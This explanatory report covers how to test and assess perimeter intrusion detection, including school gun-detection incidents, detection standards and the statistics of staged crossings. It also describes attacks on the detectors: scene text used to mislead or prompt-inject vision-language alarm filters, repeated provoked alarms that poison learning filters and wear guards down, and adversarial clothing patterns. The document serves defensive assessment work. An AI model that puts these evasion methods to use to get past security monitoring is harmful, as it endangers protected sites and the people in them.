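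Security engineers recognize that an intruder can exploit distrust of alarms by setting them off on purpose. He does not need to know how the detector works. He can cause repeated alarms without crossing the boundary and wait until the guards respond slowly or the operator lowers the sensitivity. The guards may judge each alarm correctly and still become less likely to believe the next one.

Provoked alarms can also delay the response to a real one. If 12 alarms arrive together and a guard spends 30 seconds on each, he reaches the last one after five and a half minutes, long after a walking intruder has crossed the sterile zone.

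CPNI warns about software that learns to ignore recurring alarms. Such software makes this attack easier because the attacker can trigger alarms repeatedly until the software ignores them. Operators should therefore review alarms by zone and time, and send a patrol to investigate an unusual cluster before anyone lowers the sensitivity.

### Two school gun-detection cases

Two incidents in American schools show how checking can fail. Both involved software from the Virginia company Omnilert that looks for visible guns in video from ordinary security cameras. Unlike a perimeter system, this software has to find a small object among people who are allowed to be there.

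At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the software flagged a possible gun on October 20, 2025. A student had been holding a bag of chips. The state's inspector general for education found that the student's hand movement, including its position and angle, had triggered the alert, as The Banner reported. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's own staff reviewed the alert and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed:

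| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The school district receives the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

The district's reviewers therefore correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, but not everyone who could act on it saw the cancellation right away. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only later. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, although the district says staff outside its safety department receive alerts only for awareness.

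Four students later sued the company, the county, and school and police officials. They allege that officers drew guns and handcuffed them, and that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90 percent.

Matthews also reports that Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. If both rates held throughout, 10,000 flagged objects would have led to 400 alerts and fewer than four calls. Some of the other alerts were not plain errors, because they involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

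On January 22, 2025, a student shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. Omnilert's software raised no alert about his gun for a person to check. Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that district officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible to them.

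In a later statement to WPLN News, the company said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. The same camera later produced an alert when police officers drew their guns. That alert shows the software was running, but not that it would have detected the shooter's gun at his distance. An injured student has sued the company, so it has an interest in blaming the camera's position.

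After Kenwood, the obvious precaution for a perimeter operator is to show a cancellation on the same screen as the alarm image and to name one person who may call for a response. Antioch shows the need to check camera coverage, because a reviewer has nothing to check when the system raises no alarm.

### Vision-language models as alarm filters

A vision-language model takes images with a question or instruction and answers in text. Some newer surveillance designs use one as a second check after a small, fast model has picked out suspicious video. The larger model then describes the video or classifies the event. *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (2026) studies a design where a lightweight filter near the camera sends only selected videos to a vision-language model on a server.

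The guard might see a sentence such as "a deer is walking along the inner fence" beside the clip. The operator can also let the model discard alarms it judges harmless. An alarm then reaches the guard only if both the detector and the model treat it as a possible threat, like the "both" rule in sensor fusion.

This kind of filter can still improve security if having fewer alarms to check makes the guard more reliable. In the invented figures below, the guard correctly judges 75 percent of real alarms without the filter and 90 percent with it.

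| Arrangement | Real alarms that pass the filter | Correctly judged by the guard | Real alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Good filter | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Weaker filter | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Intruder who fools the filter half the time | 50% | 90% | 45% |

With these figures, the filter must pass at least 83 percent of real alarms to be worth having. Average accuracy on nuisance alarms does not measure how many real alarms it passes.

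A second AI model can fail to notice that an image contradicts a claim. *INSPECT* (2026) tested this with videos of people assembling objects, pairing each of 60 frames with a claim about the work. The frame supported the claim in 20 cases, contradicted it in 20 and gave too little information to judge it in 20. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, identified none of the 20 contradicted claims, whichever of two ways it was asked. A verifier built for the task identified 11 of them.

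The sample is small and unrelated to fences, but it suggests that the wording of the question matters. If a model tends to accept any claim it is given, asking it to confirm "there is a person in the zone" would let nuisance alarms through, and asking it to confirm "an animal caused this alarm" could make it discard a real intruder. A buyer should ask for test results on both nuisance alarms and missed intruders, obtained with the exact question used in the product.

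### Text in the scene

Vision-language models can read text in a picture, which creates a weakness that ordinary detectors do not have. Words on a sign or garment can make the model misidentify what is in the picture, which researchers call a typographic attack. The model can also follow text as an instruction instead of answering the operator's question, which is called prompt injection.

The size of the effect varies greatly. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, which tested 99 vision-language models. Misleading text in the scene reduced their accuracy by 26 percent on average, and handwritten text had about the same effect as text added digitally.

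*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) measured how often text in a picture made models answer "sorry". Three smaller versions of a model called LLaVA never gave that answer, but the largest version gave it in 2 percent of cases with the smallest text and 69 percent with the largest text. A more capable model may therefore be easier to mislead, perhaps because it reads text better.

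Distance gives a perimeter camera some protection. On the 1,080-row camera in the earlier examples, letters ten centimetres tall cover about seven rows of pixels at 30 metres and three at 60 metres, where neither a person nor a model is likely to read them. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier attacks often depended on a particular model or question and worked poorly when physical conditions varied.

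An alarm filter may be easier to attack in another respect. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studies models on wearable devices, assumes that the attacker knows the type of scene but not the user's question. The attacker therefore looks for the text and position with the highest

average success over all the questions a user is likely to ask

A filter usually asks the same question about every alarm, so the attacker has only one question to guess.

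These experiments used research models on assembly videos, robot tasks, wearable devices or collections of pictures. None tested a deployed security product, so they cannot show how often text in the scene would mislead a commercial alarm filter.

Until such tests exist, an operator can reduce the risk by having the model describe and rank alarms without discarding any. The guard would still see the clip and could notice an odd sign or printed garment, though a guard who trusts the model may accept its description too quickly. If the model does discard alarms, checking a random 5 percent of them would catch a wrongly discarded intrusion only one time in 20. Staged crossings are a better way to test whether the model discards real intrusions. An alarm confirmed by radar or another independent sensor should go straight to the guard, regardless of the model's output.

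## What do standard performance tests measure?

The standard performance tests for perimeter systems also rely on staged crossings. Some test bodies film the crossings once and play the recordings to every product, so that all products are tested on the same intrusions. Others install each product on a test ground and send people across it over several months. Either method can measure how often a system detects the kinds of intrusion the testers chose, but real intruders may try other kinds.

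### The i-LIDS sterile-zone test

The British government's i-LIDS test, described in the Home Office's guide for manufacturers, *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011), uses recorded footage. For the sterile-zone test, the Home Office filmed a strip between two security fences from two fixed viewpoints. The system has to raise an alarm whenever a person is in the marked part of the strip.

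The Home Office divided the footage into three equivalent sets of about 24 hours each. Manufacturers could obtain the first set to train their software and the second to check it. The Home Office kept the third set private and used it for the official evaluation, so manufacturers could not tune their products to the exact intrusions in it.

The guide lists nine ways in which the actors cross the strip:

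- walking, running, or walking with a ladder
- creeping
- walking or running in a crouch
- crawling, dragging the body along the ground, or rolling like a log

The intruders in the test footage approach the fence straight on or diagonally, alone or in pairs. The footage covers day, night, dawn and dusk, and the Home Office labels each clip for rain, snow and fog. It also labels possible causes of false alarms, including foxes, rabbits, squirrels, birds, bats, insects on the camera, flickering lamps, shadows falling through the fence, and the camera's switch between colour and black and white at dusk.

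The system has ten seconds from the start of each intrusion to raise an alarm. Further alarms within those ten seconds are ignored, but any later alarm counts as false. A system that first responds after 11 seconds is therefore given both a miss and a false alarm, even if the person is still in view.

Ten seconds is a long time to allow for an alarm in a narrow zone. A person walking normally crosses ten metres in about seven seconds, so a system can get full credit for an alarm that sounds three seconds after the person has left. A site with a narrow zone needs the actual alarm times as well as the number of detections.

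Testers ignore the first five minutes of each sequence, including any intrusions. This is fair to software that has to learn the background, but the score therefore does not measure how well a system works just after a restart. An operator can test this by staging a crossing soon after restoring power to a camera.

The test also covers only part of the distance range at many sites. The guide describes sterile-zone intruders at positions where a standard test target would fill 10 to 30 percent of the screen height. With the 1,080-row camera in the earlier examples, these positions are about 10 to 30 metres away. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the system would detect someone 60 metres away, who would fill only 5 percent of the screen height.

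The evaluation uses recorded video, so it measures only the probability of sensing in the formula for system detection. It does not test the site's cameras, lighting, network or guards. The manufacturer also sets up the product for each of the two viewpoints before submitting it, while an ordinary installer may have less time and skill to adjust each camera.

### How the score combines misses and false alarms

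The Home Office combines two measures into one score. Recall, r, is the share of intrusions that raise an alarm. Precision, p, is the share of alarms that respond to a real intrusion. The score is

F = (a + 1) × r × p / (r + a × p)

The recall bias, a, sets how much recall matters compared with precision. The Home Office uses 0.65 for live alerts, where a guard has to deal with every alarm, and 75 for event recording, where false alarms matter less because an alarm only triggers a recording that someone reviews later.

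The table compares two invented systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Score for live alerts (a = 0.65) | 0.885 | 0.853 |
| Score for event recording (a = 75) | 0.802 | 0.948 |

System A scores higher for live alerts even though it misses four times as many intruders as System B. The score is a weighted harmonic mean in which recall has a weight of a / (a + 1), or about 39 percent for live alerts and 99 percent for event recording. The lower weight for live alerts makes sense if false alarms wear guards down, but the operator of a site where a single intruder could do great damage might prefer System B and hire more guards.

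The Home Office calls this score F1, but machine-learning researchers use that name for the version with equal weights, where a is 1. With equal weights, the two systems tie at 0.869. F1 scores from different vendors are comparable only if the vendors used the same version.

The score also depends on how many intrusions the testers stage. Suppose that, of 200 intrusions in the footage, System A detects 160 and raises eight false alarms, while System B detects 190 and raises 48. If the testers add another 200 intrusions to the same 24 hours, and each system detects the same share of them without raising more false alarms, both systems' precision rises. System A now scores 0.898 for live alerts and System B scores 0.911, so their order reverses although neither product has changed. A buyer would learn more from seeing the share of intrusions missed and the number of false alarms per day separately.

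A manufacturer can also choose the threshold that gives the best score. At the hypothetical site described earlier, with 200 staged crossings and one day's unwanted alarms, the best of the four thresholds is 0.5 for live alerts, which scores 0.944, and 0.3 for event recording, which scores 0.978. A product approved for recording may therefore produce far too many alarms for a guard unless the installer changes its settings, and it may then detect fewer people than it did when approved.

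To enter the evaluation, a manufacturer had to report a score of at least 0.7 on the public test footage. The Home Office warned that the pass mark was considerably higher, but it kept the exact figure secret. Products that passed went into a catalogue of approved equipment for government and critical infrastructure. A pass showed that a product's combined score for recall and precision exceeded the pass mark, but not how often the product missed someone crawling or rolling.

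### What has replaced i-LIDS in Britain

A later web page, the Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, announced that distribution of the footage would end on 30 November 2014. At the time, the testing company BRE still offered sterile-zone evaluations commercially. The Home Office has since withdrawn the page. A vendor who advertises an i-LIDS approval today may be referring to software more than ten years old.

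The test had become dated in another way. Crouwell argued in *How useful is the Home Office’s i-LIDS video analytics tests* that it suited software running on a separate computer better than analytics built into networked cameras. He ran a security company, so he had a commercial interest in newer equipment, but the test procedure supports his point. The Home Office fed recorded video into each product through a cable, and many cameras with built-in analytics have no input for a recording.

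Britain does not seem to have a direct public replacement. NPSA, which took over CPNI's work in 2023, tests perimeter intrusion detection systems in general. NPSA's *Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems Evaluation Schemes*, last updated in December 2023, lists five kinds of system. Only the scheme for sensors mounted on fences and other barriers was open to new products. NPSA had closed the other four, for buried, free-standing, rapidly deployable and wide-area systems, while it reviewed their standards.

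None of the five schemes is specifically for video analytics, and the list includes no successor to i-LIDS. A camera system might qualify as a free-standing or wide-area system, but both those schemes were closed. NPSA may have reopened some schemes since then, so buyers should ask it for the current status.

Unlike i-LIDS, NPSA's tests run products outdoors for 250 to 254 days. Testers measure the detection rate by staging attacks and the false alarm rate during ordinary operation. Eight months cover far more weather than 24 hours of selected footage but can still miss a season. A trial that begins in September would end in May, before the summer peak of insects and vegetation.

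NPSA awards one of three grades, called CLASS 1, 2 and 3, according to how well the product resists attackers of different abilities. This suits a high-security site better than a single average, because a system that detects a casual trespasser may fail against someone with training. NPSA does not publish the grades, but government and critical infrastructure sites can obtain them. Other buyers may know that a product passed but not which kind of attacker it can detect.

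The evaluation excludes attacks on control panels, power supplies and similar equipment, including some of the easiest ways to disable a system. A site has to assess these attacks separately, partly through CAPSS, the cyber assurance scheme described earlier.

A pass lasts two years. To renew it, the manufacturer gives a laboratory a list of changes to the product, and the laboratory spends about two days assessing their effect. The laboratory can recommend a partial or full re-evaluation, but otherwise NPSA requires new detection trials only after 12 years. This schedule suits a buried cable better than a neural detector, which its maker may retrain several times a year. Even a small change to the training images could alter how well the detector picks up crawling people, and nobody can reliably predict the effect from a list of changes.

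### IEC 62676-6

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the closest thing to a successor to i-LIDS in February 2026. This international standard, *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (IEC 62676-6), covers how to test and grade software that interprets surveillance video.

The standard divides the software's capabilities into two levels. Core capabilities include classifying objects and detecting simple activities, such as starting, stopping or moving in a certain direction. Complex capabilities combine these to detect scenarios such as loitering, tailgating or perimeter intrusion. A product could classify people and vehicles well but detect intrusions poorly, for example because its tracker loses people before the alarm is triggered. A perimeter operator therefore needs the result for the complete scenario.

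The standard also defines degrees of difficulty for conditions including night, poor light or strong shadows, camera shake, extreme weather and obscuration (something partly hiding the target). It separates indoor from outdoor scenes and sterile zones from busy areas. A grade is meaningful only together with these conditions, because detecting an upright person in an empty strip on a calm day is much easier than detecting someone half hidden by a bush while the camera shakes.

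One annex of the new standard gives example results from i-LIDS, and another reproduces its scenario definitions, including the sterile zone. Other annexes describe collections of test footage from China and Korea. The standard covers tests with and without ground truth, which is a record of what happens in the footage and when.

The annexes also describe a way to test cameras with built-in analytics by playing the footage on a monitor in front of the camera. This answers Crouwell's objection, but a monitor cannot reproduce the full brightness of headlights or low sun, and a thermal camera would record the warm surface of the screen instead of the scene on it. Filming the footage through a second lens and sensor could also change how fog, rain or glare in it affects the software.

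The full text of the standard is sold, but its scope and table of contents are free. Neither lists a test in which someone deliberately tries to deceive the software, whether with a printed pattern, an unusual way of moving or a replayed recording. One heading, "video abnormality detection test", could cover a blocked lens or a frozen picture. Other tests might include deception without naming it in their headings, so a site that plans to rely on a grade would need to check the full text to find out whether the standard covers deception.

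Obscuration tests can measure how detection falls when a bush hides someone's legs, but a person who studies the camera before choosing cover may hide exactly the parts the detector relies on. A good obscuration result is also weak evidence of resistance to adversarial patterns, because the comparisons with random patterns showed that adversarial patterns can have a large effect even when they cover only part of the body.

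### US nuclear guidance

The NRC's guidance for American nuclear sites, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (Regulatory Guide 5.44, 1997), sets the goal of detecting anyone who weighs at least 35 kilograms, whether they run, walk, crawl, jump or roll through the perimeter. It also sets the limits given earlier of one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day.

Thirty-five kilograms is roughly the weight of an 11-year-old child. Weight affects how a buried sensor responds to footsteps or a fence sensor responds to climbing, but a camera cannot measure it. Camera detection depends more on height, posture and contrast. In the earlier examples, a test person 1.4 metres tall covers about 94 rows of pixels at 30 metres, compared with 107 for CPNI's standard target. Testers of camera systems should therefore specify the person's height and clothing, and record the person's contrast with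 the ground.

This gap reflects the guide's age. The guide introduces sensors such as microwave beams, electric fields, buried cables, infrared beams and tensioned wires, but not video analytics. It treats cameras mainly as a way for guards to check alarms from other sensors. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* concluded in 2020 that the guide was "technically out of date", partly because new technologies need different tests.

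A draft revision, the NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), keeps the 35-kilogram goal and the limits on alarms. It is meant to clarify how sites should test whether a system is working and whether it performs well enough, and it recommends using a real ladder when testers try to cross above a sensor's detection area. However, in September 2026 the NRC's list of current guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, still showed the 1997 version as the latest issued.

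Some of the NRC's old advice remains useful for cameras. The NRC recommends collecting alarm data for the first year after installation, then setting expected rates for the site. It also asks operators to record the sensitivity settings and justify every later change. Without this record, an operator cannot tell whether the system still has the settings it had when it passed its acceptance test.

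According to the guide, the guard should also need less time to assess the alarm than an intruder needs to run through the zone and out of view. A runner at 4.3 metres per second crosses a ten-metre zone in about 2.3 seconds. If the alarm and video take two seconds to reach the guard, he has about 0.3 seconds to see the runner live. The site therefore needs a recording from just before the alarm, a wider view or a fence that slows the runner down.

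The NRC warns that any sensor may have weaknesses that a knowledgeable intruder can exploit, and it assumes in its regulations that intruders are determined and knowledgeable. A site therefore has to show more than that it meets the design goals.

### How many crossings a claim needs

Specifications often require a probability of detection of at least 90 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the true probability is P and the test crossings are independent, the chance that the system detects all n of them is Pⁿ. A system with a P of 0.9 would detect ten out of ten crossings about 35 percent of the time, so a perfect score in ten attempts is weak evidence that P is higher than 0.9.

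To find the lower bound, testers look for the value of P at which a perfect score would have only a 5 percent chance:

Pⁿ = 0.05, so P = 0.05^(1/n)

If the true detection probability were below this lower bound, a perfect score would be even less likely. With 29 crossings, the bound is 0.902, so detecting all 29 is just enough to support a claim of 90 percent.

A miss lowers the bound. With one miss in n crossings, testers look for the value of P that gives a 5 percent chance of at most one miss:

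Pⁿ + n × Pⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − P) = 0.05

| Staged crossings | Lower bound with no misses | Lower bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% |
| 35 | 92% | 87% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 299 | 99% | 98% |

One miss in 35 crossings lowers the bound from about 92 to 87 percent, which is too low to support a claim of 90 percent. Vendors of outdoor sensors commonly specify 99 percent detection, but supporting that figure takes 299 crossings without a miss. Few sites will run that many for each condition, so an acceptance test can usually support only a lower figure.

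A pass rule that allows no misses also rejects many good products. A system that detects 98 percent of crossings has a 44 percent chance of missing at least one in 29. Testers can reduce this problem by staging more crossings and allowing one miss. If the test requires 46 crossings with at most one miss, passing still supports a claim of at least 90 percent detection, but the 98 percent system passes about 77 percent of the time instead of 56 percent.

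Testers have to choose the number of crossings and the pass rule before they start. A system that detects 90 percent of crossings has about a 5 percent chance of passing a test that requires it to detect all 29 crossings. If the vendor can repeat the whole test up to five times without making any important changes to the system, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 21 percent. Buyers can't see this from a report that describes only the successful series, so they need the results of every series, including those that the testers stopped early.

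The formulas also assume that the crossings are independent, and test crossings seldom are. If one person in the same jacket walks the same route 29 times in an afternoon, the results apply mainly to that person, that route and that afternoon's light. Repeated playings of the same recording are even less independent. Tsifouti played each of her 110 intrusions ten times, which showed how consistent the systems were, but her sample still contained only 110 different intrusions.

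Pooling different kinds of crossing can make evidence look stronger than it is. In the desert tests of Deliberate Motion Analytics described earlier, the system detected all 35 crossings for each of four ways of moving. Counting all 140 together gives a lower bound of about 98 percent on the detection rate, but only for an equal mix of the four. For belly crawlers alone, the lower bound is still 92 percent.

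Measuring each condition separately requires many more crossings. To support a 90 percent detection rate for each of the nine i-LIDS approaches, by day and by night, at the near and far ends of the zone, testers would need 29 crossings for each of 36 combinations, or 1,044 in total. At three minutes each, these would take about 52 hours. A site with less time can run a few crossings of every combination to look for weak ones, then devote most of its crossings to those.

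A similar calculation applies to unwanted alarms. If they occur at random at a steady rate, d days without one give an upper bound of about 3/d alarms per day, at 95 percent confidence. Three days without an alarm would be enough to support the NRC's limit of one nuisance alarm per zone per day, but only for the weather and wildlife on those days. Collecting data for a year, as the NRC advises, is therefore much more useful than a longer run of staged crossings in one week.

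### Average results and the intruder's choice

Even a precise average can be a poor measure of security. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of people who use most approaches but only 10 percent of those who roll. If four of 200 test crossings are rolls, the expected detection rate is

0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 10% = 97.2%

A result close to that in 200 crossings would support a claim of 90 percent detection, but not 99 percent. This average detection rate applies to an intruder who picks his approach at random, in the same proportions as the testers did. An intruder who knows that the system usually misses rolling will roll every time, and nine times out of ten no alarm will sound.

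In general, if the test includes approach i with a share wᵢ, and the system detects it with probability Pᵢ, then

average = sum of wᵢ × Pᵢ

worst case = the smallest Pᵢ

The average score depends on how often testers use each approach, but the worst-case score does not. If they used all nine i-LIDS approaches equally often, the same system would average 89 percent instead of 97. A vendor could therefore raise its average by adding more walkers to the test, without improving the product.

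The average is still useful because most trespassers do not know a system's weaknesses, and an approach that rarely raises an alarm may be slow, painful or easy for a patrol to notice. If one intruder in four knew that rolling worked, the system would still detect about 75 percent of intruders. The average may be the better guide for a warehouse that mainly expects opportunistic thieves, but the worst case matters more for a nuclear site, whose regulator assumes knowledgeable intruders.

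A small number of trials may not be enough to find the worst case. If the system misses all four rolls, its probability of detecting them could still be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so the testers would know that something was wrong but not how badly. If it detects one or two of the four, they might dismiss the misses as bad luck. Any approach with several misses therefore deserves its own series of trials, however good the overall result.

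Some weaknesses appear only when conditions combine. The camera system that Dabling and colleagues tested missed most crawlers at medium contrast. A tester who started with a high-contrast walker and changed one condition at a time could have concluded that neither crawling nor medium contrast was a problem. Testers who follow IEC 62676-6 could miss a similar weakness if they test night, shake and obscuration only separately.

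Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, and a fixed list leaves out any approach that its designers did not think of. Manufacturers can also tune their products to the listed approaches, and i-LIDS encouraged this by supplying training footage. Such tuning is useful because real intruders do walk, run and crawl, but it makes a product's test results a poorer guide to how well it detects other approaches. Finding the remaining weaknesses requires testers who are free to change their methods as they learn how the system responds.

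### How to read a claim of 100 percent accuracy

Test summaries can leave out a lot. *TSA validates SightLogix perimeter security accuracy at Buffalo airport* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2012) is an example. It is a press release from SightLogix, which makes thermal cameras with built-in analytics, and it reports that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) confirmed the company's system was 100 percent accurate in more than 900 test scenarios.

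The release quotes the TSA's finding that "every alarm instance was accurately reported". The TSA may well have meant that the system missed no intruders, but the wording could also refer only to the alarms that the system raised. If 300 of the 900 scenarios had been intrusions that caused no alarm, the alarms in the other 600 could still all have been reported accurately.

The table compares what a buyer needs with what the release contains.

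| What a buyer needs | What the release contains |
|---|---|
| Number of intrusions attempted | More than 900 "scenarios", with no count of intrusions |
| Number of intrusions missed | No figure |
| Results for walking, running and crawling | No breakdown |
| Nuisance and false alarms per day | No figure |
| Season and duration | 7 to 11 March 2011 |
| Distance, light and weather | No details |
| Who ran the test | TSA evaluators |
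| Who chose what to publish in the release | The manufacturer |

If all 900 scenarios were independent intrusions and the system detected every one, the lower bound on its probability of detection would be 99.7 percent, which would be excellent evidence for the approaches and conditions tested. But running 900 scenarios in five days means one every three or four minutes over a ten-hour day. Unless several teams worked at once, many were probably close repeats of each other, so they provide weaker evidence than 900 independent intrusions would.

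The test took place in early March, when Buffalo is usually cold. Cold favours a thermal camera, so the test could not show how the system performs on a warm evening. It also lasted only five days, which is too short to measure nuisance alarms that vary over the year.

The summary leaves out the figures that another site would need to judge how far the result applies to its own perimeter. This doesn't mean that the product performed badly, and a test by an independent government team at a working airport is better evidence than a demonstration on the vendor's own site.

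Buyers can often ask for the full report. A SightLogix presentation lists three evaluations of the company's cameras, including the TSA's report on Buffalo, for which it gives a report number and a date of May 2011. The National Safe Skies Alliance's *Report List* (2025), from an American non-profit that tests airport security equipment, includes a 2023 test of a perimeter system with video analytics in Charlotte. If a vendor will not provide the full report, the buyer can ask the test body directly. The buyer should request the number of attempts and misses for each approach, the alarm log and the software version.

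## How do assessors test against an intruder who adapts?

Assessors use a vulnerability assessment to test a system against an intruder who may fail one way and come back to try another. A team tries to defeat the system, changing its methods as it learns how the system responds. The results depend on the team's skill, knowledge and time as well as on the product, so they are harder to compare between products than detection rates from a fixed list of test crossings.

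### Sandia's plan for Deliberate Motion Analytics

In September 2025, Russell set out a plan for assessing Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), Sandia's software for combining sensors. The NRC asked for the assessment after Sandia discussed its earlier trials with the regulator in July 2024. In those trials, testers did not search for a way past the system.

The plan begins with baseline runs on natural ground with short grass. At each of 11 points ten metres apart, testers walk across, run across and drag across the aluminium sphere that stands in for a crawling intruder, 33 runs in all. The runs check that the sensors and software work, so that nobody mistakes a faulty cable for a successful attack. They are too few to measure performance, because 11 detections in 11 attempts would show only that the probability of detection is at least 76 percent. The team then records nuisance alarms.

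Next, a team of Sandia security specialists and DMA's developers tries to get through undetected. After a briefing on the sensors and the algorithm, the team proposes attacks, tries them, films each attempt, and records whether it was detected. The team uses the results to propose new attacks and repeats the process several times.

Outside agencies then test the system over about a month. Russell lists specialists from the NRC, adversary teams from the Departments of Energy and Defense, and staff from other national laboratories, but treats only the NRC's participation as essential. Outsiders help because developers can overlook assumptions they built into their own software. Outsiders who cannot travel may suggest attacks by video call for Sandia's team to carry out, but they lose the chance to adjust an attack in the field.

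When an attack succeeds, the team has to work out whether a sensor or the algorithm failed. One sensor may also miss a person while DMA still detects them through the others, so the team needs each sensor's log as well as the final result. If the developers change the algorithm, the team repeats the baseline runs to check that the change has not reduced detection or increased nuisance alarms.

Russell expects any vulnerability to show up in the detection results. But those results would not reveal an attack that sets off alarms until the guards stop believing them. Recording only "detected" or "not detected" also scores a late alarm the same as an early one, unless someone takes the times from the video.

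The plan excludes cyberattacks because most of the code was still under development. Sandia intended first to rewrite it in a more robust programming language and put it through a US government risk-management process. The rewrite could change how DMA detects people, so the physical tests may need to be repeated on the finished version.

Sandia National Laboratories (2026) has studied cyberattacks on physical security separately, by simulating a fictional reactor site. The simulation includes the effects of false camera images, disabled sensors and defeated door locks, and covers 16 combinations of attacked systems. Such a simulation can show what would happen if an attacker disabled the cameras, but not whether an attacker could disable them.

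Sandia planned the outside agencies' tests for March or April 2026. At the end of April, Russell still listed the assessment as in progress. On 22 August, the Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program, which issued the plan, included it but no results in *Physical Security*, its public list of reports. The lack of published results does not show whether the tests took place on time or what the results were, because Sandia expected from the start to restrict the report.

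### Methods from machine learning

Machine-learning assessors have more precise terms for describing attackers. A taxonomy and glossary from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life at which they occur.

An attacker's goals include breaking a model's integrity, availability or privacy. At a fence, an attack on integrity, the main focus of Sandia's plan, makes the system miss an intruder. An attack on availability makes the system useless, for example by flooding the guards with alarms. An attack on privacy might extract a copy of the detector for the attacker to practise on.

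An attacker can also interfere during training, which researchers call poisoning. Software that learns to ignore recurring alarms can be poisoned even after installation. Assessors can test for this by staging repeated harmless alarms for several weeks and then checking whether the system still responds to a person in the same place.

CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the whole system, from black-box attackers, who have only limited access. NIST also uses a level between them, gray-box. The table applies these levels of knowledge to a perimeter.

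| Level | Example of what the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Black-box | A view of the cameras from public ground, and the chance to see whether a patrol comes |
| Gray-box | A copy of the same product, but not the site's settings |
| White-box | The detector's weights, the alarm rules, the thresholds and every camera's view |

The US military research agency DARPA has funded tools for running such attacks. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme produced software and data that anyone can download. The software includes the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences, and Armory, a platform for running them under repeatable conditions. An assessor can use both on a perimeter detector if the vendor provides access to the model.

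GARD also produced APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. It is less useful for testing perimeter cameras, because the patches are meant to make detectors report objects that are not there. A detector that none of the patches fool could still miss a person in patterned clothing.

A newer DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build an AI red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would. According to DARPA, researchers usually test attacks in simulation or in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, so the risks in actual operations remain largely unknown. The same is true of most published attacks on surveillance cameras.

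DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a red team that has to consider several sensors at once, including colour cameras, thermal cameras and lidar. DARPA will give the team different amounts of information about the system to compare what attackers with different access can achieve. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, has said that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could combine different kinds of attack.

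AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, reports that SABER will run for about two years in four stages. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for one of the companies involved. DARPA's public descriptions of SABER cover its aims and methods but give no test results, so for now perimeter assessors can use only its approach.

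### A test sequence for one site

A site can run its cheap tests first and use the results to narrow down what the expensive ones have to cover. Take a hypothetical site with one kilometre of fence, fixed cameras and a sterile zone 20 metres wide. A runner crosses the zone in about 4.7 seconds and a walker in about 14. The operator wants an alarm before the intruder leaves the zone and a correct decision from the guard within 30 seconds of the alarm. A later alarm or decision counts as a failure.

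For the cameras and software, the operator wants at least 90 percent of each kind of crossing to raise an alarm in time. The earlier calculation of confidence bounds showed that 46 crossings with at most one failure support the conclusion that this target is met.

| Stage | Question | Trials | Measure | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded footage with added degradation | In which conditions does the software miss ordinary crossings? | 46 walks, 46 runs and 46 crawls, each in five versions | Alarms in time, and seconds from entry to alarm | At most one failure in each combination; the others go on to live tests |
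| Simulated patterns | Could clothing hide a person at this site's distances? | The 46 recorded walks in four kinds of clothing | The same, plus alarms lost compared with ordinary clothing | At most one failure for each kind of clothing |
| Printed samples on a test range | Does the effect survive printing, cloth and a real camera? | 46 walks in each of four garments | The same, plus the person's position at the alarm | At most one failure for each garment |
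| Live attempts at the site | Can a team that adapts get past the cameras and guards? | Ten days of free attempts, then 46 unannounced crossings | Seconds from entry to alarm, and from alarm to decision | No repeatable way through, and at most four failures in the 46 |

**Recorded footage.** The team films the 138 crossings with the site's own cameras and never gives the footage to the vendor. It makes four altered copies of each clip, one each with added fog, image noise, camera shake and stronger compression. This gives 690 clips but only 138 independent crossings. Added fog can imitate the loss of contrast with distance, but not drops on the camera window or the glow around a lamp, so the team should compare the fogged clips with footage from real foggy nights when it can.

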